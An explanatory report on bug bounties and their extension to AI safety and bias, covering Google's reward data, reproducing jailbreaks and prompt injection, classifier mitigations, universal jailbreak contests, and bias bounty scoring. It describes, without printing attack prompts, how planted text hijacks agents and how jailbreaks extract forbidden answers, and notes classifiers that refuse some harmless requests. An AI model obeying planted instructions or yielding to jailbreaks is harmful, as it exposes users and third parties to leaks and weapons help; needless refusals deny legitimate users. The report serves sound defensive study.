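# How well bug bounty incentives transfer to AI safety and bias

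## How a bug bounty works and what its rewards achieve

A bug bounty is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws in its systems. These outsiders, called bug hunters, may be full-time specialists, employees of other firms, academics or hobbyists. The organisation normally pays them only for results, not for their time. Google has run its main programme continuously since November 2010 and paid over $17 million to more than 700 people across all its programmes in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Mozilla run their own programmes, and many smaller firms use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

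AI developers have extended bug bounties beyond security. A safety bounty pays for reports of harmful or unsafe AI behaviour, whether or not it is a conventional security flaw. A bias bounty, sometimes run as a one-off prize contest, pays people for showing that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. "Flaw" here therefore means any condition or behaviour of a system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm.

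### The steps and their assumptions

The company begins by publishing a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports. Google's scope includes nearly all of its own web services that handle reasonably sensitive user data. It excludes companies Google bought less than six months ago and sites run by its vendors. The scope also gives hunters permission to test the listed systems, which they need because probing someone else's computers can break anti-hacking law. Google tells hunters that it cannot authorise tests on third parties' systems.

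A bug bounty's scope comes with a price table. Google sets its prices by what an attacker would gain and on which system. A flaw that lets an attacker run code on a Google server earns up to $101,010 on the most sensitive services, $75,000 on an ordinary Google application and as little as $1,337 on a low-priority acquisition. One that lets an attacker run code in a victim's browser earns between $200 and $20,000. A panel makes the final decision on every payment, but to set the prices, the company must still be able to rank flaws by severity before anyone has found them.

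Then the hunter searches, unpaid. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, modelled the gamble that an expert hunter takes. With the notation slightly simplified, the expected payoff is

R = Kₛ · Pₛ · (r + pₛ) + Kₙ · Pₙ · pₙ − F

Here Kₛ and Kₙ stand for the severe and non-severe flaws in the product, Pₛ and Pₙ for the hunter's chances of success with each, and pₛ and pₙ for the bounties. The term r is the reputation that a severe find brings, and F is the cost of the effort, which the hunter bears whatever the outcome. A company can direct more effort towards severe flaws by raising pₛ, but a high bounty has little effect if hunters doubt they will find any.

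A hunter must prove that a flaw exists. Google asks for a demonstration that works quickly, steps that reliably reproduce the flaw, and a realistic attack scenario. It judges impact by what the hunter has shown. It halves the reward for a poor report and adds 50% for an exceptional one. An exceptional report must include a root-cause analysis and a proposed patch, which removes the specific flaw, or an effective mitigation, which only makes it rarer or less harmful. These requirements assume that the flaw is repeatable, so an engineer who follows the steps should see what the hunter saw.

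Next, triage staff check each report for validity, severity and novelty. At Google, most reports lead to no confirmed flaw. If a report passes these checks, the company pays the hunter, provided that nobody reported the same flaw earlier. Google calls this rule "First in, best dressed". A later report of the same flaw is a duplicate and usually earns nothing, even if it arrives only seconds after the first. Google's *Duplicates* says this has happened once. The rule makes sense if flaws are discrete, so that triage staff can tell whether two reports describe the same one, and if a company needs to hear of each flaw only once.

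Finally, the company patches the flaw, and the hunter may publish it. Google promises to respond promptly and fix the flaw within a sensible time, and it asks hunters for reasonable notice before they disclose it. Hunters who go public early usually forfeit the reward. The last assumption is that the flaw can be repaired. The patch should close that particular hole for good, giving the company a lasting improvement for its money.

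Ordinary software does not fully meet these assumptions. One report to Google can turn out to involve several flaws once it reaches the product teams, and reports that look different can share an underlying cause. The repair assumption often fails in Google's separate bounty for abuse, the harmful use of features that work as designed, such as flooding a map listing with fake reviews. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contrasts a security loophole, which "requires a fix", with abuse risks, which are often inherent to a feature and call for protections against exploitation at scale. Rewards for reporting abuse risks depend on impact and probability, up to $13,337.

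### What happened when Google raised its prices

There is little good evidence on what higher rewards achieve, despite the money companies have spent on bounties. The best evidence comes from *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written by a team based largely at Google Research with access to the company's records. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after barely changing its rewards since 2013. It left rewards for the least important systems unchanged.

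The researchers included every distinct, confirmed vulnerability reported to the programme between January 2023 and December 2024, except those from special grants and live events. This gave them 957 vulnerabilities from 487 people. They compared these with 367 vulnerabilities from two other Google programmes, for abuse and open-source software, whose rewards had not changed.

Their main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in flaws hunters report per month divided by the percentage change in the average reward per flaw. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the average reward goes with a doubling of reports. Below 1, reports grow more slowly than rewards. The calculation uses the amounts Google paid, not the maximums in its price table. Across all flaws, monthly reports rose by 36.6% and the average reward by 177%, which gives an elasticity of 0.206.

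| Kind of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier (the most sensitive systems) | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit (reports of exceptional quality) | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| All flaws | 35.38 | 48.33 | 0.206 | 0.088 to 0.451 |

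The top-tier figure rests on few cases. The shares that Wang and colleagues published imply that Google had been receiving about one top-tier flaw every three months, and then received about twenty in half a year. The interval is therefore very wide, though even its lower end is well above 1. The interval for high-merit reports includes 1, so the response there may have been less than proportional.

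Average pay for high-severity flaws more than tripled, from about $2,292 to $7,558, but reports of them rose by only 55%. This complicates the view that more money produces more serious findings in general. Since tier describes the target of an attack and severity describes the attack itself, the new rewards most likely moved hunters towards particular targets far more than they increased the supply of serious attacks. The share of reports about Google's ordinary applications also fell by about half, which fits this interpretation.

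The evidence that the reward caused the total increase, about 13 more flaws a month or 37%, is weak. The monthly average was clearly higher after July 2024 than before (p = 0.007), but any upward drift over the two years could produce such a difference. The researchers therefore tested for a sudden jump in the month of the change and estimated 10 extra flaws a month, with an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. Because a hard flaw can take months to find, they also tested for a change in the slope of the monthly counts. Neither result was distinguishable from zero. A further test indicated that two separate trend lines fit the data better than one, but it cannot identify what caused the trend to change.

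Another possible explanation for the rise is that Google split its cloud products off into a separate programme in October 2024, with its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws, the overall rise disappeared. That check has problems too, because cloud products had supplied roughly 40% of the programme's flaws and a large grant drew top hunters away from the remaining programme in December 2024.

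The evidence of an effect is stronger for the most valuable flaws. Top-tier reports jumped by 2.3 a month at the change (p = 0.028), and both top-tier and high-merit reports still rose significantly when the cloud flaws were removed. The two comparison programmes showed no significant rise in any category. Wang and colleagues call the top-tier jump their closest thing to causal evidence, but warn that some outside event could have caused it.

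A gain for Google is also not necessarily a gain for security overall. Google was the only big programme to raise its rewards in this period, so it may have drawn hunters away from others. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), an earlier study of 35 programmes on HackerOne, found that each newly launched programme reduced submissions to the existing ones. It is also unknown whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws anyway.

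The increase came from few people. A small group of new hunters was unusually productive, and established hunters found more top-tier and high-merit flaws than before. The number of newcomers per month stayed roughly constant after the change, and most newcomers never find a valid flaw. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two types of hunter. Professional hunters treat the work as a major source of income, so a higher reward can redirect their effort or draw them from another company's programme. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using a product, or search as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but paying them more than that changes little.

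The researchers inferred this from the pattern of results, as they had no information about anyone's occupation or work for other companies. But it would explain how elasticity can be low overall and high in the top tier. It also helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites Sridhar and Ng's earlier estimate of a low median elasticity as evidence that hunters are motivated by reputation rather than the bounty. Google's overall elasticity is just as low, but its top-tier elasticity suggests that this conclusion is wrong for the hardest and best-paid work, an exception that a median can easily hide.

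Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly because AI tools for finding and reporting flaws spread the following year. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had stopped taking product reports in its open-source programme, one of the study's two comparison groups, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google still uses rewards to steer effort, however. Kovacs (2026) reported in October, in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, that Google had quadrupled base rewards for memory-safety flaws in its browser after earlier reductions. The 2024 elasticities are best treated as a baseline for human hunters, and nobody has yet published comparable figures for safety or bias bounties.

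### From software to AI

Proposals to extend bug bounties to AI predate the chatbots that now attract most AI bounties. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on AI-related threats, raised the questions of whether AI vendors should pay for AI-specific exploits, whether governments or charities might pay where vendors would not, and what the equivalent of "patching" would be. That May, the legal scholar Amit Elazari Bar On proposed an "Algorithmic Bug Bounty" for bias and deception, and predicted that it would take years before a "bias bug" cost a company as much as a massive data breach. In August, Rubinovitz argued in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* that people who found bias had little recourse except the press and received no compensation. He assumed that each company would define bias by its own values, and he expected spam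 and a reluctance to hire triage staff. In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues took up the proposal in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and recommended that developers pilot both bias and safety bounties. They warned that there is "not a perfect analogy" between security vulnerabilities and the limitations of AI systems, and left open how to set prices, evaluate submissions and deploy fixes. Departing from the security model, they suggested that a developer might pay for a flaw it had no ready way to fix, because telling users about the flaw is useful in itself.

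Actual programmes followed slowly. Twitter (2021) ran what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, a one-week contest over its image-cropping software. OpenAI opened a bounty for conventional security flaws in April 2023, and Infosecurity Magazine counted 409 rewarded vulnerabilities by March 2026. Google's and Microsoft's AI bounties also date from 2023, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting. Anthropic's 2024 bounty covered model behaviour itself. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited hunters up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty for AI risks that fall outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability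 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme excluded jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI turned its separate bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology into an ongoing private programme with a top reward of $50,000.

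## Proving and repairing a flaw in a model

Google's engineers expect to repeat a bug hunter's steps, get the same result and then fix the flaw. With a language model, the same steps may not give the same result twice, and even when they do, there may be no flaw that engineers can fix in the usual way. A model's tendency to help someone build a weapon is a general weakness, so a bounty program needs some way to decide when a hunter has found it.

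### Flaws that appear only some of the time

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. Results can vary even more with agents, which are models that browse, send email or run code for a user, because a web page or inbox may change between runs. Triage staff may then fail to reproduce a harmful answer that a hunter did record.

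OpenAI's public safety bounty deals with this by setting a minimum reproduction rate for prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants text in material that someone else's agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent treats the text as instructions. To qualify, the text must "reliably hijack" the agent into a harmful action or a leak of sensitive information, and the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement gives no figure for the other agent risks it lists. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the programme's general rules require every issue to be consistently reproducible.

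Some arithmetic explains the appeal of a high threshold. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works half the time, staff who try it five times have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, so they can check it in minutes. If it works 1% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that ten tries will all fail. But an attacker who tries that same attack 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attack is planted in text that 100,000 agents read, it will hijack about 1,000 of them.

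The threshold is therefore more useful for triage than for measuring danger, which also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much harm one success does. The assumption that attempts are independent matters too. Someone who tries to send 500 suspicious requests from one account may lose the account long before finishing, whereas text planted on a web page reaches many different users and gives the developer less warning.

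*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement far too high, since a terrorist group might need only one successful jailbreak. The essay also quotes a softer rule from the programme, under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result is not "a one-off fluke". The announcement does not explain how this rule fits with the 50% minimum.

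Hunters could supply that kind of proof. Someone who runs an unchanged attack 500 times, logs every run and gets five successes has strong evidence of a rare flaw, with a success rate near 1% (95% interval roughly 0.3% to 2.3%). Ten failed checks by triage staff would not refute the log, because even an attack that works a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. However, somebody has to pay for the 500 runs, and the staff must either trust the log or repeat many of the runs.

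By the essay's count, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports at the time of writing. The essay suggests the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but that it may also be that few people know of the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly. OpenAI does not publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders cannot tell how many were rejected because they could not be reproduced.

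### Patches and mitigations

In conventional security, a good proof of a flaw makes it much easier to repair. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now pays a bonus for high-quality reports in its security bounty because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug. If the bug is a missing permission check, an engineer can add the check and repeat the hunter's steps to confirm that they no longer work.

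Even a jailbreak that works every time does not identify a faulty line of code that the developer can correct. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together in training, and no single one of them makes the model answer a dangerous question. The developer can retrain the model on better answers, which makes the bad answer less likely for similar prompts but can also change answers to unrelated ones. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate filter that scores requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Both are mitigations rather than repairs, because another jailbreak may still make the model produce the forbidden answer.

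Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the benefits and drawbacks of such a filter. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. An earlier prototype refused so many harmless requests that it might have been impractical to deploy.

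Anthropic also gave a rate for a more recent repair. When it brought back its model Fable 5 in July 2026, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, a new classifier blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If exactly 1% of attempts still succeeded, 500 independent tries would almost guarantee a success, as in the worked example above. This is why developers combine filters with monitoring. At that rate, an attacker who loses their account after 20 tries has an 18% chance of success, though a determined one may open more accounts.

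A filter, unlike a corrected line of code, can also be made more or less strict. Anthropic trains the Fable 5 classifiers with an adjustable "safety margin", so they block some benign cybersecurity requests as well as dangerous ones. A wider margin stops more attacks but frustrates more legitimate users. Anthropic has to decide how wide to make it, and cannot get the answer from a bounty hunter's report.

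OpenAI said it excluded model safety from its original bounty in 2023 because safety issues are hard to fix. In its rules, which TechTarget quoted, it described them as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and said they often need substantial research. OpenAI asked people to report these issues separately, and would pay for reports about the content of a model's answers only if that content had a verifiable security impact on a service the bounty covered.

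OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty relaxed the exclusion but kept much of the reasoning behind it. Reports must include clear recommended steps or mitigations, and OpenAI will not pay for "general product improvements". The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google pays a bonus for a proposed repair, whereas OpenAI requires one, even though outside hunters cannot inspect the model's weights or training data. This requirement favours flaws in the ordinary software around a model. For instance, if an agent can send private files without asking, a hunter can recommend a confirmation step.

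Some AI flaws can be repaired this way. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeatedly tested OpenAI's safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened between rounds. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by enforcing its usage policies.

### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the rules on reporting flaws at 264 AI companies, which they took from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market analyst. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies. The other 168 had at least a contact address, and 48 of them mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Two researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 passages from those 48 policies and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which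 corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816). The lead author then labelled the rest.

The table shows how often the policies placed some of the main kinds of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access (reaching data without permission) | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization (acting beyond one's permissions) | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
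| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies' published rules accepted data access in 9 of 9 mentions, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucination in 1 of 7. These numbers are small and don't show how companies decide on actual reports. A company whose policy never mentions AI may still act on an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also could not measure private programmes, which is a serious gap for jailbreaks.

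Eight companies justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the supposed attack as expected behaviour for a model. Five cited poor reproducibility, including Meta, which excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Four considered the risk low. Only two, one of them OpenAI, argued that patching was impossible. Although that objection is prominent in debate, few companies raised it in their policies. They more often doubted that the flaw caused harm that merited a reward.

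Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". The first argument is reasonable when a jailbreak produces rude language, but not when it produces instructions for a weapon, because the weapon could harm other people.

There is also a case for treating AI flaws like any others. Piao and colleagues describe an "outcome-oriented" view, in which a violated security goal is a flaw whatever caused it. If an attacker's command leaks private data, the company has a vulnerability whether the command exploited a database or a language model. The difference matters to the engineer who must repair the flaw, but not to the customer whose data leaked. The survey fits this view well, since companies accepted AI flaws in 29 of 32 mentions when policies defined them by the security goal at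 stake, such as data access or system integrity.

The argument is weaker for hallucination and harmful output, which violate no conventional security goal. Piao and colleagues compare AI models with spell-checkers. They argue that nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive text, but people now expect AI companies to prevent a wider range of harms. A developer can meet that expectation by defining its own goal. Once Anthropic or OpenAI has decided that a model must not give detailed help with biological weapons, a jailbreak that obtains such help violates a stated goal as clearly as a data leak does.

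Bug bounties outside AI also cover problems that can't be fully fixed. Google's abuse programme pays for reports of risks that the company can only reduce, and Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued for paying in some cases where no fix is ready. A report is less valuable when the flaw can't be fully repaired, but it still gives the developer an example to use in improving its filters and some evidence of how weak they were. The developer doesn't get a permanent fix, and the evidence loses much of its value when a new model replaces the old one.

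### Universal jailbreaks as a fixed target

A single forbidden answer is poor evidence of danger, because it may be incomplete or no better than what a search engine would return. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore focused their largest safety bounties on universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic believes pose the greatest risk of real-world harm.

The developer writes a fixed list of forbidden questions, names the model in scope and defines a win as getting detailed answers to all of them with one jailbreak. This turns a broad weakness into a pass-or-fail test, so hunters know what they must show and the developer can set the prize in advance without ranking every harmful answer by severity. The list also tests reliability. If a jailbreak works on each question half the time, independently, it will clear five questions in one run about 3% of the time and ten questions about 0.1% of the time,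 although hunters may be able to try again.

Anthropic's first bounty of this kind tested the prototype classifiers and used ten questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak.

The company then opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Two days in, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI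 Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the two announced prizes and added awards for the other two winners, for a total of $55,000.

The borderline case shows that the target still required judgement. Anthropic had to decide how much a jailbreak could change between questions and still count as one jailbreak. It also had to decide when an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, and used an automated grader to compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that a rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short.

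A win proves that there was at least one way to get past that version of the system on those questions. It does not show how many other ways there were or whether the answers would have worked in a laboratory. Anthropic also pointed out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. The grader gave them instant feedback, and the company left its classifiers unchanged all week when it could normally have responded to attacks. Real attackers have other advantages, since they face no one-week deadline and may not need answers to all eight questions.

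Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours was not strong evidence that none existed. Under a rough model in which testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate per hour of effort, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. The later result, one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, is well within that range. The two contests used different classifiers, questions and participants, so their results cannot show whether the defences had become weaker.

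Anthropic (2025) moved the search to an earlier stage that May, offering invited hunters up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed, which gave it a chance to strengthen them first. When that bounty ended, participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4. By 2026, Anthropic's private programme offered up to $35,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay.

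Anthropic has also tried a graded approach. In July 2026 it launched a HackerOne bounty for jailbreaks that get past Fable 5's safeguards and help with cyberattacks, and it proposed a five-level scale for rating their severity, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. The scale considers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it works, and how easy it is to discover and weaponize, so it can register a partial breach that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

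OpenAI's biology bounty began in July 2025 with a ten-level challenge for ChatGPT agent, announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). The next round covered GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that cleared all ten questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI cut the list to five questions, kept the $25,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak, and said it could give smaller awards for partial wins.

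OpenAI later replaced these rounds with an ongoing private programme. It covered GPT-5.5 only until 27 July 2026 and then only GPT-5.6, so hunters must start again as models change. Participants apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, that agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Secrecy keeps successful jailbreaks from people who would misuse them, but it also stops participants from telling outsiders whether anyone has won, so the lack of an announced winner is not evidence that the safeguards held.

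## Pricing bias and other harms, and who answers for them

A pass-or-fail test lets a developer price a universal jailbreak in advance. Bias is harder to price because people disagree about which kinds of unequal treatment count as flaws and how much worse one case is than another.

### Ranking access and ranking bias

Security teams can rank flaws by what an attacker gains, as Google does, because some kinds of access include others. Someone who can run code on a server can usually read the data on it too, so running code ranks above reading data. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores flaws from 0 to 10 using fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidential data the flaw exposes. In an example HackerOne gives companies, a flaw that lets an attacker extract only user preferences and interface settings from a database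 over the internet scores 5.3, which is medium. If it exposed all the confidential data, it would score 7.5, which is high.

The scale still leaves room for judgement. In HackerOne's example, the company raises the rating to high because the attacker gets direct access to the database. But the hunter can see the score, the adjustment and the reason for it, and can dispute any of them.

Bias has no agreed unit of this kind. A photo tool that crops out dark-skinned faces and a hiring tool that rejects more women do different sorts of damage, and neither harm includes the other, whereas an attacker who can run code can also read data. Measures of fairness can conflict even within one system. A hiring tool might select men and women at the same rate and still reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Whether that is a flaw depends on which measure the company has adopted.

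### Twitter's scoring rubric

Twitter had to write its own rubric for valuing harms in its 2021 contest on its image-cropping algorithm. In 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, had tweeted that the algorithm favoured his face over that of a Black colleague, and many other users then ran their own tests (Tech Brew, 2021). Twitter's own study found racial and gender bias in May 2021, and the company largely stopped using the tool. In July it gave outsiders the model and code and a week to find further harms. Rumman Chowdhury, whose team organised the contest, told Tech Brew that the rubric was the hardest part. Researchers had classified harms before, but she found very little work that put a value on each one.

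*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), a survey of such contests, describes the rubric. Each report started with points based on the type of harm. Denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than reputational, psychological or economic harm, and harms from ordinary photos earned more than those that needed a doctored image. Four judges then multiplied the points according to the harm's severity, the number of people affected and how likely it was. For doctored images, they considered how easy the attack was instead of how likely. Other multipliers covered creativity and the quality of the argument and evidence.

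The table applies the main steps to two imaginary reports. All of its numbers are invented.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Crops sometimes leave out older people | Crops often demean trans people |
| Points for type | 20 | 20 |
| Severity | × 1 | × 2 |
| People affected | × 3 (10 million) | × 1 (20,000) |
| Likelihood | × 1 | × 1 |
| Score | 60 | 40 |

Report B describes a harm twice as severe for each person, yet it scores a third less. In a contest, that gap can decide whether a hunter wins anything. Twitter made five awards, from $500 to $3,500, and about 25 entrants got nothing. A hunter who expects B to finish behind A has little reason to look for B. The Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that campaigns against harm from AI, made this objection in a 2022 report on bounties. According to Kucenko and colleagues, its researchers warned that rewarding reach discourages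 hunters from looking for biases against small groups, such as trans people. The League's researchers also criticised Twitter for withholding the winners' scores, which would have shown how the judges used the weights.

Counting reach is defensible. In the example, 500 times as many people suffer harm A, so a company that wanted to reduce total harm would rank A far ahead of B. The invented multiplier of 3 is already generous to B. But a company that always ranks harms this way may never fix those that affect small groups. It could instead score the share of a group that a flaw affects. It would then have to decide which groups count, since a hunter could define a group of three people and show that the tool fails all of them.

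Twitter's contest exposed more varied harms than the objection might suggest. Bogdan Kulynych won first prize for showing that the algorithm could amplify social expectations of beauty, and the contest also exposed harms to elderly people, disabled people and users of Arabic, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). The Verge's *After accusations, Twitter will pay hackers to find biases* reported that Twitter's team had been asked before the contest about caste bias, which developers in California might easily miss. Chowdhury made a similar argument for the contest in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, saying that companies often respond only to the loudest voices, while affected groups lack contacts who could help them. The range of winning entries supports her, but we can't tell from it which harms people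 chose not to look for.

### Who judges a harm

Some members of Queer in AI, a group of queer AI researchers, entered Twitter's contest and thought the rubric missed common harms to queer people. In 2022 they held a workshop where nine teams of about three to five people criticised and redesigned bias bounties. Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) report the discussions in *Bound by the Bounty*.

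The company that runs a bounty writes the rubric, so a harm that nobody there recognises may never appear in it. One team pointed out that financial firms often lack the diversity to start discussing harm to queer people, let alone evaluate it. Another participant gave the example of child protection services. Some marginalised families experience these services as tearing them apart, while the staff believe they are doing good, so the two sides would rate the severity of the same decision very differently. The participant therefore wanted an agreed process for creating severity scales instead of a single scale.

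Proving a harm can require people to disclose personal information, which security hunters rarely have to do. Someone who reports how a system treated them as a queer person may have to reveal that they are queer, and one team warned of "forced outing". Teams asked for anonymous reporting and extra safeguards for young people, but anonymity makes it harder for triage staff to ask follow-up questions or check that an incident happened.

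Some of the teams' proposals do not fit an ordinary bounty. One team asked whether companies should use algorithms in hiring at all. If they shouldn't, the remedy is to withdraw the product. Participants also wanted affected communities to have the power to veto a system. Kulynych similarly argued, after winning Twitter's contest, that much harm comes from a system's design and the company's pursuit of profit, so the company may see no bug to fix.

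The workshop is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how many queer people share these concerns, because everyone there was attending an academic conference on AI fairness. Only two of the nine teams discussed who should own a bounty, and participants also saw value in bounties as a way to open up the search for bias. Dennler and colleagues go further than many of the teams and argue that bounties cannot audit AI effectively unless communities own them. Community ownership would change who writes the rubric, but somebody would still have to speak for people who disagree with one another. One team asked whether the same power structures would reappear.

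Google's panel also makes the final decision on security rewards, but Google and bug hunters already agree that outsiders should not be able to run code on Google's servers.

### Paying for a better model

The strongest positive case for bias bounties is *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022), whose design needs no panel of judges. Hunters submit a rule that picks out a group and a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the existing model. The organiser tests both on labelled examples it has kept back. If the improvement is large enough, the organiser uses the new model for members of the group and the existing model for everyone else.

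The hunter's model supplies the proof. A high error rate would not be enough, because some cases are hard for any system, such as recognising a covered face. A better model shows that the developer could have done better. It is also the repair, and the size of the improvement gives a natural price:

fall in overall error = μ · Δ

Here μ is the group's share of users and Δ is the fall in the group's error rate. If a group makes up 10% of users and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or one percentage point.

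Since error cannot fall below zero, these improvements eventually run out. Suppose a model starts with an overall error of 15%, every accepted report lowers it by at least half a percentage point, and the organiser pays $1,000 per point. The organiser can then accept at most 30 reports and spend at most $15,000. In practice, the organiser has to estimate each improvement from a sample, which makes the limit less strict, but an ordinary bug bounty has no comparable limit because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains.

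Groups overlap, so a repair for young people could make results worse for Black people, even after an earlier repair had helped them. The organiser therefore retests its earlier models on every group that hunters have already identified, and restores an earlier model for a group if it did substantially better. Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method on US census data with 11 demographic groups, and errors generally fell. However, the order in which reports arrive can matter a great deal to one group. When they submitted the groups in two different orders for a model predicting employment in New York, the final overall error differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

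Small groups are at a disadvantage here too. Cutting the error rate by ten points for 1% of users lowers the overall rate by only 0.1 points. At $1,000 per point, that would earn $100, a tenth of the reward for the same improvement in a group ten times larger. An organiser who required an overall improvement of at least half a point would reject it.

The organiser could lower the threshold, but it would need far more data to tell small improvements from chance. The number of labelled examples that guarantees reliable checking is

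n = 65 · ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where U is the number of reports, δ is the accepted risk of a wrong decision and ε is the smallest overall improvement that the organiser must not miss. Extra reports cost little, because U is inside a logarithm. But an ε ten times smaller requires a thousand times as many examples. With 1,000 reports, a 5% risk and an ε of one percentage point, the formula gives about 690 million examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the census experiments used far fewer, setting aside a fifth of datasets that ranged from about 22,000 to 197,000 records.

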